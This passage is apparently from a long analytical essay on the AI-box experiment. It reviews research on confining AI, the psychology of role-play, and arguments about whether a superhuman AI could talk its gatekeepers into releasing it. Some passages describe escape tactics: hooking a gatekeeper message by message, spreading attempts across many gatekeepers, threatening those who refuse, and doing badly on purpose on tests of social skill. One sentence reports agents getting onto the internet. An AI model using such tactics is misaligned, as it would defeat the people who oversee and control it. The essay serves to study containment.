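One of these controls directly limits a boxed AI's ability to persuade people. If the oracle can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", each answer carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. A letter carries up to log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits, so spelling out a 100-letter plea would take about 300 answers. Armstrong points out that the AI could still steer people through the content of its answers.

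Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, also made modest claims for confinement. He proposed a protocol for a more secure environment that "might delay" the harm a superintelligence could do while people benefited from it.

### "Replicated by others"

Yampolskiy returned to the subject with two colleagues in *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016), a survey of the software and hardware that could hold an AI of human-level general intelligence or above during testing. In a short passage on human weaknesses, they write that Yudkowsky persuaded gatekeepers to let him out despite a monetary incentive to refuse, and that the result "was replicated by others". They cite Yudkowsky's page, Corwin's message of July 2002 and Tuxedage's post of September 2013.

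Other AI players did get out, but a scientist who reads "replicated" will probably imagine that somebody followed the same procedure and regularly got the same result. Corwin and Tuxedage both changed the conditions, and Corwin left no reliable count of his releases. Tuxedage announced two wins in the title of his post, but he won one of them as the gatekeeper, by keeping the AI in. When Babcock and his colleagues were writing, Tuxedage had reported three releases and three refusals as the AI player. They don't mention his losses or Yudkowsky's, or how small the monetary incentive was in the two games on Yudkowsky's page.

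Their conclusion is more careful than their account of the evidence. They write that a sufficiently clever AI "might" convince or trick an operator, and that the trials suggest an untrusted AI above some level of intelligence should not be allowed two-way conversations. At a higher level still, they would handle even its log files with great care. These precautions are sensible even if most gatekeepers would hold out, because one release could cause a disaster. They also cite a psychology experiment on implanting false memories of having committed a crime, which is published evidence that people can be manipulated.

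Yampolskiy had suggested limiting an AI's output to answers to a few multiple-choice questions. Babcock and his colleagues call this effective but say that it would severely reduce the AI's usefulness and make it harder to study. Overall, they argue that engineers should start building containers now. They also propose mock exercises in which a security researcher takes the AI's place and sees what he can do. These exercises somewhat resemble the AI-box experiment, except that the researcher would mainly be attacking the software.

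### "Even well-designed boxes are useless"

The strongest claim comes from *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible* (2018), in which Hippke and Learned imagine a radio message from aliens that contains an AI program and an invitation to run it. The AI offers to answer questions from a galactic library. The recipients build a computer for it in a box on the Moon and surround it with fusion bombs. The AI might offer a cure for cancer in return for 10% more computing capacity, or talk at night to a guard whose daughter is dying. Hippke and Learned write that current research indicates that "even well-designed boxes are useless", and that a sufficiently intelligent AI will be able to persuade or trick its keepers into releasing it.

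They cite Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's paper on oracles and a 2016 volume on security for the Internet of Things, but not Yudkowsky. Readers will see a reference to "current research" without learning that it goes back, at least in part, to a few private games. They will also misunderstand Armstrong's view, since he defended imperfect boxes. The claim has also become more certain, from what an AI could "probably" do in 2002 to what it "will be able" to do.

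Hippke and Learned also argue that if there is some chance of escape in every period, the AI will eventually be free. This is correct if the chance stays above some fixed positive level and the experiment never ends. With a 1% chance of escape each year, the probability that the AI has escaped after *n* years is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% after a century and 95% after three. But if the keepers learn from experience and the chance halves each year, the total probability of escape can never exceed 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + …, or 2%. The keepers could also end the experiment by setting off the bombs after a month of questions.

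In Yudkowsky's trials, one person had the sole power to open the box, so they can't show which of these cases is realistic. A colleague of Arenamontanus suggested ordinary prisoners as a useful counterexample. Presumably many argue for their release, but very few get out that way, because they face a system of guards, rules and penalties. Arenamontanus wasn't sure that such a system would hold a superintelligence, but it is a well-designed kind of box that none of the recorded games has tried.

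Boxes can also fail in other ways. In 2026, several OpenAI agents got onto the internet during a series of cyberattacks. People who want to show that confinement is difficult can now cite this case instead of a role-play, though it is evidence about software rather than gatekeepers.

Hippke and Learned say that a risk-averse reader would have to destroy a complex message from space, but they think the risk is very small and strongly encourage people to read any message that arrives.

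Equally strong claims were common in conversation long before 2018. One forum user recalled that whenever a newcomer to AI safety suggested boxing, the standard response was that it can't be done. The same user complained that the academic papers, including Armstrong's and Babcock's, discussed only whether containment was feasible, which left the impression that containment would be enough to make AI safe.

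### The sceptics' version

*AI-box experiment*, an article on a sceptical wiki, is the most quotable hostile summary. It criticises the secrecy and the omission of losses from Yudkowsky's page, and the second criticism is plainly justified. It also traces the idea to Hannibal Lecter, the murderer in *The Silence of the Lambs* who talks a fellow prisoner into suicide, and to someone's wish to see him do it over text-only chat.

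But the article has errors of its own. It claims that Yudkowsky beat his own "acolytes" and lost to outsiders, and that his record shows only how convincing his ideas are to people who already hold them. If the five gatekeepers had been three followers and two outsiders, the wins and losses would match those groups by chance one time in ten, so the pattern would be mildly interesting. However, the article gives no grounds for the labels, and it later describes the gatekeepers as random people who challenged Yudkowsky. The two gatekeepers of 2002 disagreed with him about boxes, since he played only against people who advocated them. Shulman still supported boxes after letting Yudkowsky out.

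The article's better objection is that the experiment assumes people are persuadable, whereas many cling to a dogma despite all argument and social pressure. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the trials as a measure of how people in general respond to persuasion, but it doesn't answer the narrower claim that some people who expect to refuse will give in.

The article also concedes that consistent success by the AI player would strongly support Yudkowsky's claim, because the gatekeeper has nearly every advantage. The AI player was released in three of five games, which is hardly consistent success but is more than one would expect if the gatekeeper only had to wait for time to run out.

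One forum user, who thought critics were being too hard on the experiment, argued that the ideal test would be to copy the universe, import a superintelligence and watch what happened to a realistic set of safeguards. Since nobody can do that, the user said, people have substituted a smart human and a single gatekeeper, which is "obviously testing something".

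## What role-play can show about real decisions

Yudkowsky had told Sandberg that a role-playing game should give both sides a fair chance, which his own experiment did not have to do. A game designer who finds that the AI never escapes will change the rules until it sometimes does, and the release rate then mostly reflects the designer's taste. Yudkowsky wanted an experiment in which the AI might never escape. But his gatekeepers were still role-playing. They knew that the prisoner was a man at a keyboard and that typing the words of release would free nobody, while onlookers wanted to know what they would have done with a real AI. Social psychologists spent much of the 1960s and 1970s arguing about how far behavior in role-play shows what people would really do.

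### Acting out obedience

The argument grew out of experiments that deceived their participants. In the most famous, Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer, rising in 15-volt steps to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake, but 65% of the volunteers in the standard version continued to the maximum. Herbert Kelman proposed in 1967 that researchers should instead tell people the truth and ask them to act as if the situation were real. Jonathan Freedman objected in 1969 that under most circumstances this meant going back to the days when "intuition and consensus took the place of data".

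Part of the trouble was that "role-play" covered two activities. In the passive kind, a person hears a description and says what he or somebody else would do. In the active kind, he acts out the situation with props and other actors. Freedman's criticism fits the passive kind well. Yale students and psychiatrists failed to predict Milgram's results, and Don Mixon later got predictions ranging from no obedience to 90% obedience by changing the description.

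Someone who says he cannot imagine releasing an AI is doing passive role-play based on a description he made up, and even a flawed game would be a better test of what he would do.

Active role-play came closer to Milgram's figures. Mixon used a paper diagram of the shock machine and read out the other parts himself, and six of his ten male players went to 450 volts. In *A Role-Playing Simulation of Obedience*, Geller (1975) staged a much fuller version with Milgram's original equipment. He recruited 102 men through newspaper advertisements, told them the shocks were fake and the other people involved were acting, and asked them to be themselves in a "real" situation. He analysed 11 men separately because they knew of Milgram's work. The rest each played one of three versions of the experiment, and two judges rated from videotape how involved each man had been.

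The table gives the share who went to 450 volts.

| Version | Milgram's deceived volunteers | All of Geller's role-players | Most involved third | Least involved third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65% | 52% | 50% | 70% |
| Experimenter gives orders by telephone | 22.5% | 33% | 22% | 56% |
| Learner takes part only if he can stop when he likes | 40% | 50% | 40% | 70% |

The role-players overall were within 14 percentage points of Milgram's volunteers in every version, and the most involved third came closer still in two of the three. Geller thought involvement made role-play work. But each third contained only nine or ten men, so one different decision would change a group's result by at least ten points. The middle third also doesn't fit the pattern, since only 30% of them went to the end in the standard version. And the judges' ratings matched the men's own reports of their involvement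 in only one of the three versions.

The least involved men obeyed the most, as Geller had expected. Someone who never forgets that the shocks are fake has no reason to stop, and carrying on takes less effort than defying the experimenter. In the box game, saying no takes the least effort, so the same detachment should lead to refusals. This would fit Dorikka, who joked throughout and kept the AI in. It also means a detached gatekeeper's refusal is poor evidence of what he would do with a real AI.

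Movahedi (1977), in *Role Playing*, doubted that matching percentages proved anything. He pointed out that nobody had observed obedience itself, since Milgram saw people press a lever and Mixon saw people act as if they were pressing one. Mixon's six men might have been obeying him or playing the role of an actor. A release in the AI-box experiment is ambiguous in the same way. When Tarwedge let pinkgothic's AI out, he may have been persuaded, or he may have done what his character would have done at that point in the story.

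Movahedi didn't accept involvement as a solution either. He agreed that acting can make people truly anxious, guilty or angry, but thought this had no bearing on a theory unless the experiment also created the conditions the theory was about. By this reasoning, the distress that Datawitch and pinkgothic reported can be real without showing that a gatekeeper with a dangerous machine would make the same choice.

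Role-play can wear down a commitment. Geller describes the Grindstone Experiment, a 31-hour simulation in which people tried to defend an island, if possible without violence, and some who were committed to non-violence abandoned their norms. Philip Zimbardo stopped his simulated prison after six days instead of the planned fourteen because of the strain on the players. These cases make it easier to believe that sincere gatekeepers gave in. They don't show whether the same people would have given in outside a game, where breaking a commitment does lasting damage.

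### Imagined choices and real ones

Milgram's experiment was itself staged, so it is an awkward standard for judging role-play. Other researchers have offered people a similar choice, both hypothetically and with something at stake.

People seem to act less kindly than they predict when they must choose between money and another person's pain. FeldmanHall and colleagues found in 2012 that people were more willing to harm others for profit when the choice was real. Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, note that people pledge more money to spare others from electric shocks than they actually give up.

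Results for the trolley problem are less consistent. In its usual form, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, replaced the people with mice. They told each of 192 students that a cage of five mice would get a very painful shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send the shock to a cage with one mouse. 16% didn't press the button. Of 83 other students who only read about the situation, 34% said they wouldn't press it. The students' answers to ten standard written dilemmas predicted what they said about imaginary mice, but not what they did with the real ones.

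The shocks were fake, and the students were on average 55% sure that no mouse would get one, so even the "real" choice was partly hypothetical to them.

The finding about prediction is also weaker than it looks. Evans and Brandt pointed out that a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another do not show that the groups differ significantly. They compared the groups directly and found no significant difference. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, accepted the point but replied that their study was too small for that test, with less than a 50% chance of detecting even a medium-sized difference.

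Colman and colleagues had earlier compared real with hypothetical choices in a trolley-like study about meals for children at a Ugandan orphanage, and got the opposite result from the mouse study. Bostyn and Roets suggest that the type of stake may explain this. Their students had to inflict pain on a mouse in front of them, while the meals study involved taking away a benefit from children on another continent, weeks later. A gatekeeper's choice involves both kinds of stake, because he gives up whatever the AI offers if he refuses and may cause harm if he agrees. We therefore can't tell from the trolley studies whether a gatekeeper in a game would be firmer or weaker than a real one.

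Later studies found that imagined choices have some predictive value. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 people decided whether two volunteers or a third person would receive a real, painful shock. Answers to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted what people did, according to the study's summary, though Bostyn, in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, calls the connection "very modest". Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, put other participants' $1 bonuses at stake and found that 301 people's choices in imaginary dilemmas predicted their real choices four to five years later.

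People who are firm in a hypothetical case are somewhat more likely to be firm in a real one. But the share of people who choose each option can shift in either direction when the stakes become real, so there is no standard correction for a release rate measured in a game.

About a third of the participants in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* changed their decision when they faced the same choice a second time, mostly to spread the pain fairly. The AI-box experiment normally ends after one conversation, but a real gatekeeper might have to refuse the same AI every day for a year, and his earlier refusals could make him feel that he owed it something.

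### Tabletop exercises about advanced AI

People who work on AI policy also use role-play, usually in groups. In *Intelligence Rising*, which Shahar Avin devised at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, players act out a race to develop advanced AI. The organisers want to make radically transformative AI feel more plausible to students and to government and corporate policy teams, teach them lessons from AI governance research, and study how they think about such a future.

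Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, draw on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. They report, among other patterns, that AI races are destabilising, that international cooperation is crucial for avoiding catastrophe, and that corporate and national interests are hard to align.

Those 43 games are about as many as all the recorded AI-box games together, but the organisers' second purpose interferes with the third. Players will probably conclude that races are dangerous if the exercise was designed partly to teach them that. The evidence also comes from the memories of the people who ran the games. These problems matter less if the aim is to find ideas worth testing. Movahedi exempted that use of role-play from his criticism, because researchers would still have to test the ideas in some other way.

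The AI-box experiment has one advantage over tabletop games, which is that the AI player has to persuade someone. In a tabletop game, a player speaking for an advanced AI can claim to have a brilliant plan without having one, and a facilitator decides whether it works. The AI player in Yudkowsky's experiment can likewise claim to have a cure for cancer, but can't simply declare that the gatekeeper is convinced. If persuasion is what leads the gatekeeper to release the AI, that persuasion is real, even though the AI and the stakes are imaginary.

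### How the game differs from a real box

The table lists the main differences and whether each makes release easier or harder in the game than it would be in reality.

| In the game | With a real boxed AI | Release in the game is |
|---|---|---|
| Release frees nobody and costs the gatekeeper a bet at most | Release could be a catastrophe | Easier |
| The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed time | He could leave, or switch the machine off | Easier |
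| He decides alone and may not consult real colleagues | He could ask for advice, or need a second person's consent | Easier |
| The AI player decides what tests of the AI show | A test could expose a lie | Easier |
| The gatekeeper volunteers, often out of curiosity | The owners could choose and train him | Easier |
| The AI player is human | The AI might be far more able | Harder |
| The AI player has a few hours | The AI might have months | Harder |
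| Tricks and accidental leaks do not count | Any way out would do | Harder |
| Refusing a promised cure costs nothing | Patients might die without it | Harder |
| The gatekeeper knows that nobody is suffering in the box | He might not be able to tell | Harder |
| He knows that the AI player is trying to get out | The AI might pass for a harmless tool | Harder |

Some differences between the game and a real decision could make the gatekeeper either more or less likely to release the AI. A gatekeeper in a game may want to win or may want a good story, and the agreed backstory could help either side, depending on what it says about the AI's makers.

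### Why the differences do not cancel out

The differences in the two halves of the table may not cancel out, so the game may not be even roughly fair. One defender of the game admitted that the two sides need not balance exactly, but still thought that wins by a human with such handicaps were at least weak evidence about a superhuman AI. If the handicaps were the only differences, the release rate in the game would be a minimum for the real one. Because other differences favour the AI player, the game's rate is neither a minimum nor a maximum.

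Nobody knows the size of any of these effects. The release rate of 44% in the documented games is odds of about 0.8. Suppose that the differences that help the AI player multiply the odds of release by *e*, and that those that hinder him divide the odds by *h*. The odds for a real box would then be

0.8 × *h* / *e*.

If we know only that *e* and *h* each lie between 2 and 100 (invented limits, and not especially wide ones), the real release rate could be anything from under 2% to about 98%. The errors cancel only if *h* equals *e*, and nothing in the record supports that assumption.

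Even this formula is too simple, because it treats the effects as separate. An AI's greater ability matters a lot if the gatekeeper has to listen for two hours, but hardly at all if he leaves after one minute. A second gatekeeper might stop any human player but only delay an AI that has months to work on both of them. Fear of a catastrophe might make a gatekeeper so firm that extra skill hardly helps, or a more skilful AI might know how to exploit that fear.

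Each real box would also need its own correction, because its owners decide whether the gatekeeper works alone, whether he has to reply and whether anyone checks the AI's claims. If Movahedi's doubt applies and some gatekeepers released the AI because it suited the story, a multiplier can't correct for that. Those releases would have to be removed from the count, and outsiders can't tell which they are.

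Researchers could measure some of these effects by changing one rule at a time, as Geller did with Milgram's versions. For example, they could let only half the gatekeepers consult a friend. If consulting a friend halved a release rate of 44%, they would need about 70 games in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or roughly three times as many games as anyone has reported. The same method would work for the time limit, the duty to reply and the size of the stake. It could not measure the effect of having a human play the AI, because there is no superhuman player to put in the other group.

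## Arguing from human persuaders to superhuman ones

Nobody can put a superhuman player at the AI's keyboard, so people who want to know how one would do have to reason from the human players. The usual argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A human playing the AI has sometimes obtained a release, by text alone, from a gatekeeper who meant to refuse.
2. A superhuman AI would persuade such a gatekeeper at least as well as the human did.
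3. Therefore a superhuman AI would sometimes obtain a release too.

The conclusion follows if the AI and the human face the same gatekeepers under the same rules. A real box would differ from the game in ways that could make escape more or less likely, and the argument also has weak points that don't depend on those differences.

The conclusion is also modest. If human players got out in one game in twenty, the premises imply only that the AI would get out at least that often. Concluding that it would usually get out requires adding that the AI would be much better than the human players, and that most gatekeepers have some weakness that a much better persuader could exploit. Concluding that it would always get out requires adding either that every gatekeeper has such a weakness and the AI would find it in time, or that the AI gets many attempts and needs only one success. The disputed claim,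 which Yudkowsky called "very strong", is that a superhuman mind can take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. His games support that claim only with some of these added premises.

### Does intelligence bring persuasive skill?

A superhuman AI could type anything that a human player could type. If the words alone made the gatekeeper give in, the AI could match the human player by sending the same words, and do better by thinking of more persuasive ones. But the AI would have to know which words to send, and the gatekeeper would have to react to them as he would to a person's. A reader of the LessWrong post *slightly super persuasion will do* suggested that what works for a big, scary-looking man is probably different from what works for a small child, or for something the listener takes to be an AI.

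The web developer Maciej Cegłowski doubted that greater intelligence would bring the necessary understanding of people. In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk he published on his site Idle Words, he complained that "general intelligence" can mean reasoning like a human, skill at designing AI, the ability to model human behaviour, or fluency in language. He was especially suspicious of the idea that intelligence is like processor speed, so that a smart enough mind could emulate any less intelligent one, even if the two work very differently. He said that a mind much smarter than ours might, for all anyone knows, be crippled by despair.

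A reply on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that mental abilities overlap a great deal. People with more working memory do better at almost every demanding mental task, and the abilities that let humans build submarines and particle accelerators evolved to solve quite different problems. On this view, a better problem-solver would also be better at persuasion. A forum user described how an AI that could simulate a listener accurately could try many arguments on the simulation and then use whichever worked.

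There is an evolutionary reason to expect persuasion to be harder for machines than other skills. For a very long time, the ability to persuade others has probably affected how many children people had, while the ability to prove theorems has not. Another reader of the LessWrong post therefore expected machines to overtake humans in mathematics long before persuasion. The same reader became less sure after seeing how well language models argue in writing.

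Practice may matter too. One forum user argued that language models learn about people by reading, which teaches the models to predict what people do but not how to change it. Real practice would need a lot of paid volunteers, or other AIs as stand-ins. Somebody replied that AI companies already hold records of enormous numbers of conversations, some of which end with the user saying he is convinced.

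The measurements so far support the second premise for one kind of task. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems changed people's views on policy more than champion debaters did, but only tied with coached debaters when the AI had to write at human speed and length. Scale alone seems to help modestly. According to *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), making a model ten times larger adds about 1.6 percentage points of persuasion, and later training by developers can matter more. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between model families, but it covered too few studies to rule one out.

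Persuasive skill therefore seems to grow with general capability, but not in strict proportion to it. The result about speed and length also suggests an easy precaution: limiting how much a boxed AI can write. That might not hold back a far more capable system, which might be able to persuade people without writing much.

The argument also assumes that the AI tries to get out. Cegłowski thought an AI might use its great persuasive powers only to get people to bring it brownies, and gave the example of his cleverest roommate, who lay around playing *World of Warcraft*. MIRI answered that an AI with limited ambitions is possible but unlikely by default, because specifying a goal to maximise is easier than specifying laziness.

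### The cat that won't get into the carrier

Cegłowski's main examples are animals. Stephen Hawking, he said, could spend his whole career studying cats and still not talk his own cat into its carrier. Einstein, whom he described as burly, would have had to use force, and might have struggled even then. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns mounted on trucks set out to kill emus, but the emus scattered and the soldiers failed. A parent has similar trouble persuading a stubborn two-year-old, even though the child understands some of what the parent says.

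According to MIRI, Einstein could have trained the cat with rewards given enough time, and longer conflicts favour the cleverer side. For example, people once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. MIRI's more important reply was that humans are easier to influence through text than cats are, because they routinely act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning. An argument, a job offer or blackmail can sway a person but not a cat. MIRI also pointed out that an AI could hire somebody online to put the cat in the carrier, but an AI whose only contact is the gatekeeper could not do this.

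*AGI Analogies* gives a different reply, in which a cat vows not to move from its spot. The cat could prepare for another cat trying to tempt it away, but not for a human with a laser pointer, because no cat would ever think of one. The dot on the carpet triggers a low-level part of the cat's brain, and the cat breaks its vow. An AI as far above humans as humans are above cats might find something that works on humans in the same way.

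The laser pointer illustrates an unforeseeable method well, but it doesn't work through words. Someone who could only meow at the cat through a closed door would have far less chance of influencing it. The AI can only send the gatekeeper text, so the question is whether some text could affect a person the way the dot affects a cat. Tuxedage, an AI player with more experience than most, did not believe any easy trigger would work on everybody.

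The cat example doesn't challenge the first premise, because humans have persuaded human gatekeepers even if Hawking couldn't get his cat into its carrier. It undermines the second premise only if an AI could become so unlike people that it would be worse than another person at persuading them. Cegłowski thought that if the gap between AI and humans were big enough, the AI might be no better at thinking like a human than humans are at thinking like cats. But an AI that learned from human writing could probably still imitate a good human persuader.

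### A limit set by the listener

Some gatekeepers might refuse whatever anyone said to them. Each gatekeeper has a limit, the highest chance of release that any possible conversation could produce, and no AI could exceed it, however intelligent. When a human player obtains a release, it shows that this gatekeeper's limit was above zero, but it does not show what other people's limits are.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 gatekeepers in 100 would refuse whatever anyone said to them, and that a good human player persuades 20. The best possible AI could then persuade at most 60. It would usually succeed, at three times the human's rate, but it would still fail with the other 40.

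If gatekeepers differ like this, the owners of a box could choose the firm ones. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* argues that the people who played gatekeeper were not the strongest opponents available. AI safety researchers have thought a lot about strange scenarios and are unusually willing to change their minds in response to arguments. These qualities are good in most jobs, but they make it harder to guard something cleverer than yourself, much as the wisest characters in Tolkien's story are the wrong people to carry the Ring.

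Cegłowski's talk describes a defence that such a guard could use, which he took from the writer Scott Alexander. As a young man, Alexander was convinced by one crank history after another, although they contradicted each other. He concluded that he could not trust his own sense of being convinced, and called this attitude epistemic learned helplessness. Cegłowski applied it to visitors in funny robes who make an irrefutable case that a UFO is coming. A listener can ignore their case because everything else about them suggests a cult. A gatekeeper could likewise treat a brilliant argument for release as a warning sign, because a dangerous AI would be the most likely to produce one.

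MIRI objected that people who judge by surface patterns would have bet against the Wright brothers, and that one has to examine the arguments. That is good advice for someone forecasting technology but much worse for a gatekeeper, because his opponent chooses which arguments he hears.

Someone may know all this and still fail to act on it under pressure. *Another argument that you will let the AI out of the box* relies on the common experience of losing an argument, believing the other side for a while, and then noticing a simple flaw in their case after a walk. If the right argument could make someone a fanatic for an hour, that would be long enough to open the box. Requiring a night's sleep before any release would be a good defence, but not in Yudkowsky's game, where the AI player can announce that the night has passed.

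Choosing a gatekeeper whom nothing could persuade also creates a problem. One forum user argued that if the owners wanted the box to stay shut forever, they would lock it and destroy the key. They appoint a gatekeeper because they think some evidence could justify opening it, so a gatekeeper who does his job must have a standard that an AI can meet. A hostile AI would then try to fake that evidence. This argument is strong against a gatekeeper who both questions the AI and decides on release, but weaker if the owners use the AI's answers and never intend to release it.

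Another forum user gave a reason to think that few people are immune. The best salespeople, politicians and cult leaders each fail with most people, but most people may be susceptible to one of them. An AI that combined all their skills could then persuade most people using only skills that humans already have. Suppose that ten persuaders can each win over one person in ten. If each has an independent chance with each listener, at least one of them will succeed with 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of people. If all ten succeed with the same gullible tenth of the population, the combined figure is still 10%. One gatekeeper's record is weak evidence that different players succeed with different people. SoundLogic had held out in every earlier game as gatekeeper before he gave in to Tuxedage.

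### One sentence or one letter

Persuasion also depends on how much the persuader gets to say. Yudkowsky once suggested a harder game in which the gatekeeper can win at any moment by typing "AI DESTROYED" and has told his friends that he will do so immediately. The AI player can have one sentence ready to send. Yudkowsky thought he would have a decent chance against a gatekeeper who believed he could contain a superhuman AI, if the stakes were huge enough to make Yudkowsky play again. Carl Shulman, who had released him in an earlier game, expected him to do badly.

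One reader looked up the chat system's maximum message length, about four tweets, and guessed that it was too short for superhuman intelligence to help enough. The reader argued that there must be some length below which this is true, because even the most convincing single character wouldn't convince anyone of much. Nobody seems to have seriously argued that there is no such threshold.

A keyboard has about 100 characters, so a gatekeeper could read every one-character message in advance and check that none would persuade him. If each character of English carries about one bit of information, 500 characters allow roughly 2⁵⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰, different messages. Nobody could check them all, and a cleverer AI has plenty of room to choose a better one than a human would. But having more messages to choose from doesn't guarantee that any will work. Research on single political messages has found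 signs of a ceiling on persuasiveness, though Bocconi University, in an article on one such study, says that conversation and personal tailoring may shift it.

However, the first sentence only has to make the gatekeeper read a second one, not win the AI's release. Novelists try to do this with every opening line, and one reader thought that even a human playing the AI could manage it. Another named the strategy after Scheherazade, who stayed alive in the *Arabian Nights* by telling stories that her husband wanted to hear more of. A limit on message length is therefore weak protection unless the gatekeeper also limits the number of messages.

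### Defeating the claim of impossibility

People often reject the argument because they can't think of anything the AI could say. Yudkowsky replied in his 2008 essay that this only means their brain's search hasn't found a path yet. He also advised readers of his protocol to "respect the unknown unknowns".

He is right that a failed search is weak evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that some argument would move him. If one exists, he might have a 90% chance of failing to think of it in an evening, and if none exists, he is certain to fail. His failure therefore lowers the probability that a winning argument exists from 50% to 0.9 / 1.9, or about 47%. But his failure isn't evidence that one exists either. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, and the games are one possible source.

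A defender of the experiment on LessWrong argued against the claim that superintelligences are easy to box because no level of social skill could talk a way out. If human skill is sometimes enough, the defender reasoned, nobody can dismiss the danger from superhuman skill. Read this way, the trials are an existence proof and don't need a high success rate, so Yudkowsky's two later defeats and the many gatekeepers who held out don't weaken the argument.

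A critic replied that the games prove this only if they reproduce the conditions a real gatekeeper would face. The defender answered that the critic could use a difference between the game and reality to argue that real AIs are hard to box, but that this would change the topic and not be an objection to the experiment. The critic then imagined an experiment in which a coin toss decides whether the AI gets out. Anyone could object to that design without having a view about real AIs.

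The AI-box experiment provides some evidence, though the critic is right that a bad test proves nothing. It tests whether a person who expects to keep saying no in a game can do so, and some people could not. That doesn't refute someone who said only that he would never release a real AI, because he has not yet faced that choice.

### Whether anyone would build such a box

Even if the conclusion is true, it may not matter. One forum user called the experiment a straw man, because anybody serious about boxing an AI would see free conversation with a lone human as the obvious weak link. Others suggested stricter arrangements, including a script that destroys the AI as soon as it sends any text. Someone observed that these arrangements came progressively closer to not having an unsafe AI with a gatekeeper at all.

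Developers have mostly released their AI systems to the public instead of confining them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. They also warn that AI systems with the wrong objectives could influence the people who audit them. In the LessWrong post, the heads of AI companies are the first and most obvious targets of persuasion. Although none of these people guards a boxed AI, each of them can give an AI more freedom, and the argument from human to superhuman persuaders applies to them as much as to a gatekeeper.

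The developers could also measure an AI's social skill first, or prevent it from acquiring any, and anyone who expects this to be easy will find the argument uninteresting. The first premise makes it harder, because if a human's skill was sometimes enough, an AI that only matched a good human player would be too persuasive. Current systems have beaten expert humans in conversations about policy, though those conversations don't measure how well an AI can argue for its own release. An AI that wanted to get out would also have a reason to do badly on a test of its social skill.

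A box that sometimes fails can still be worth having. Another forum user pointed out that locks, passwords and seatbelts also fail sometimes. Several imperfect precautions together might at least give people time to react.

### A hundred conversations

The LessWrong post made a similar argument about seizing power rather than escaping a box. A friend of the author had argued that a society can't be taken over as suddenly as a hacker takes over a computer, because people adapt to new tricks and push back. The author replied that a superintelligence could do whatever Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte did. The author conceded that most people with such ambitions fail and that luck plays a part, but argued that an AI could support many human allies at once and concentrate on those who made progress.

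An AI with many attempts needs only a small chance of success in each. If every conversation carries a 2% chance of release, and the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one release in 100 is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

Independence means that the outcome of one conversation doesn't change the probabilities in any other. This assumption is doubtful for several reasons, and the table shows how much the result depends on it. The numbers in the table are all invented, and every row uses a 2% chance of release in the first conversation.

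| Assumption about the 100 conversations | Chance of at least one release |
|---|---|
| Each has an independent 2% chance | 87% |
| All are with one gatekeeper; half of gatekeepers have a 4% chance each time and the rest never give in | 49% |
| All are with one gatekeeper; two in 100 gatekeepers give in at once and the rest never do | 2% |
| Gatekeepers learn, and the chance falls by a tenth of its value each time | 18% |
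| The AI learns, and the chance rises by 0.1 percentage points each time | 99.9% |

The figures in the second and third rows are lower than in the first because each refusal is evidence that the gatekeeper is hard to persuade. Under the second row's assumptions, a gatekeeper who has refused 50 times is about eight times as likely to be immune as persuadable, so the next attempt has much less than a 2% chance of succeeding. The AI would do better to try someone else. If it could talk to 100 randomly chosen gatekeepers once each, and any of them could release it, its chance of release would return to 87%.

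Different gatekeepers may not be independent either. If they have all had the same training, an argument may work on all of them or on none. They could also influence each other. One forum user suggested that the AI could persuade each gatekeeper that one of the others was bound to give in, and promise to punish everyone except the one who released it. But gatekeepers who compared notes would learn the AI's methods.

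Owners who require several people to agree are relying on independence too. If three committee members each have an independent 2% chance of giving in, the chance that all three do is 0.02³, or eight in a million. One forum user thought a committee of mutually suspicious people would be much harder to convince than one person. Another replied that this was like making a five-inch fence half an inch higher, because a group is several copies of the same kind of brain. If one argument would convince either all three members or none of them, the chance that all three give in is 2%.

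## Con artists, cults and social engineering as evidence about gatekeepers

The percentages in those examples are invented, because nobody has run enough box games to measure real ones. But people outside the games are also pressured to break rules, at the risk of losing their jobs and sometimes their freedom. In a few cases, someone has counted how many gave in.

### The tailor shop at Clinton

On 6 June 2015, two convicted murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, escaped from Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in northern New York. Joyce Mitchell, a civilian who supervised the prison tailor shop, had smuggled in some of their tools and promised to drive the getaway car. The public broadcaster BTPM (2018) reported that investigators discovered she had a romantic relationship with the inmates. Mitchell knew the men were prisoners who wanted to get out, so she resembles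 a gatekeeper more closely than most victims of confidence tricks.

Most of the public account comes from New York's Inspector General, Catherine Leahy Scott. According to WAMC's *Inspector General Releases Scathing Report On Prison Escape* (2016), her 150-page report drew on interviews with Sweat, Mitchell, a guard called Gene Palmer, other staff and inmates. Police had killed Matt during the manhunt, and the people left to interview had reasons to describe themselves as manipulated or careless rather than corrupt.

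The men had far longer than a box game allows, and they worked on Mitchell face to face. The plot ran for at least twelve weeks, since Sweat spent 85 nights out of his cell working in the tunnels under the prison, according to Lake Oconee Breeze's *On one-year anniversary of dramatic prison break*.

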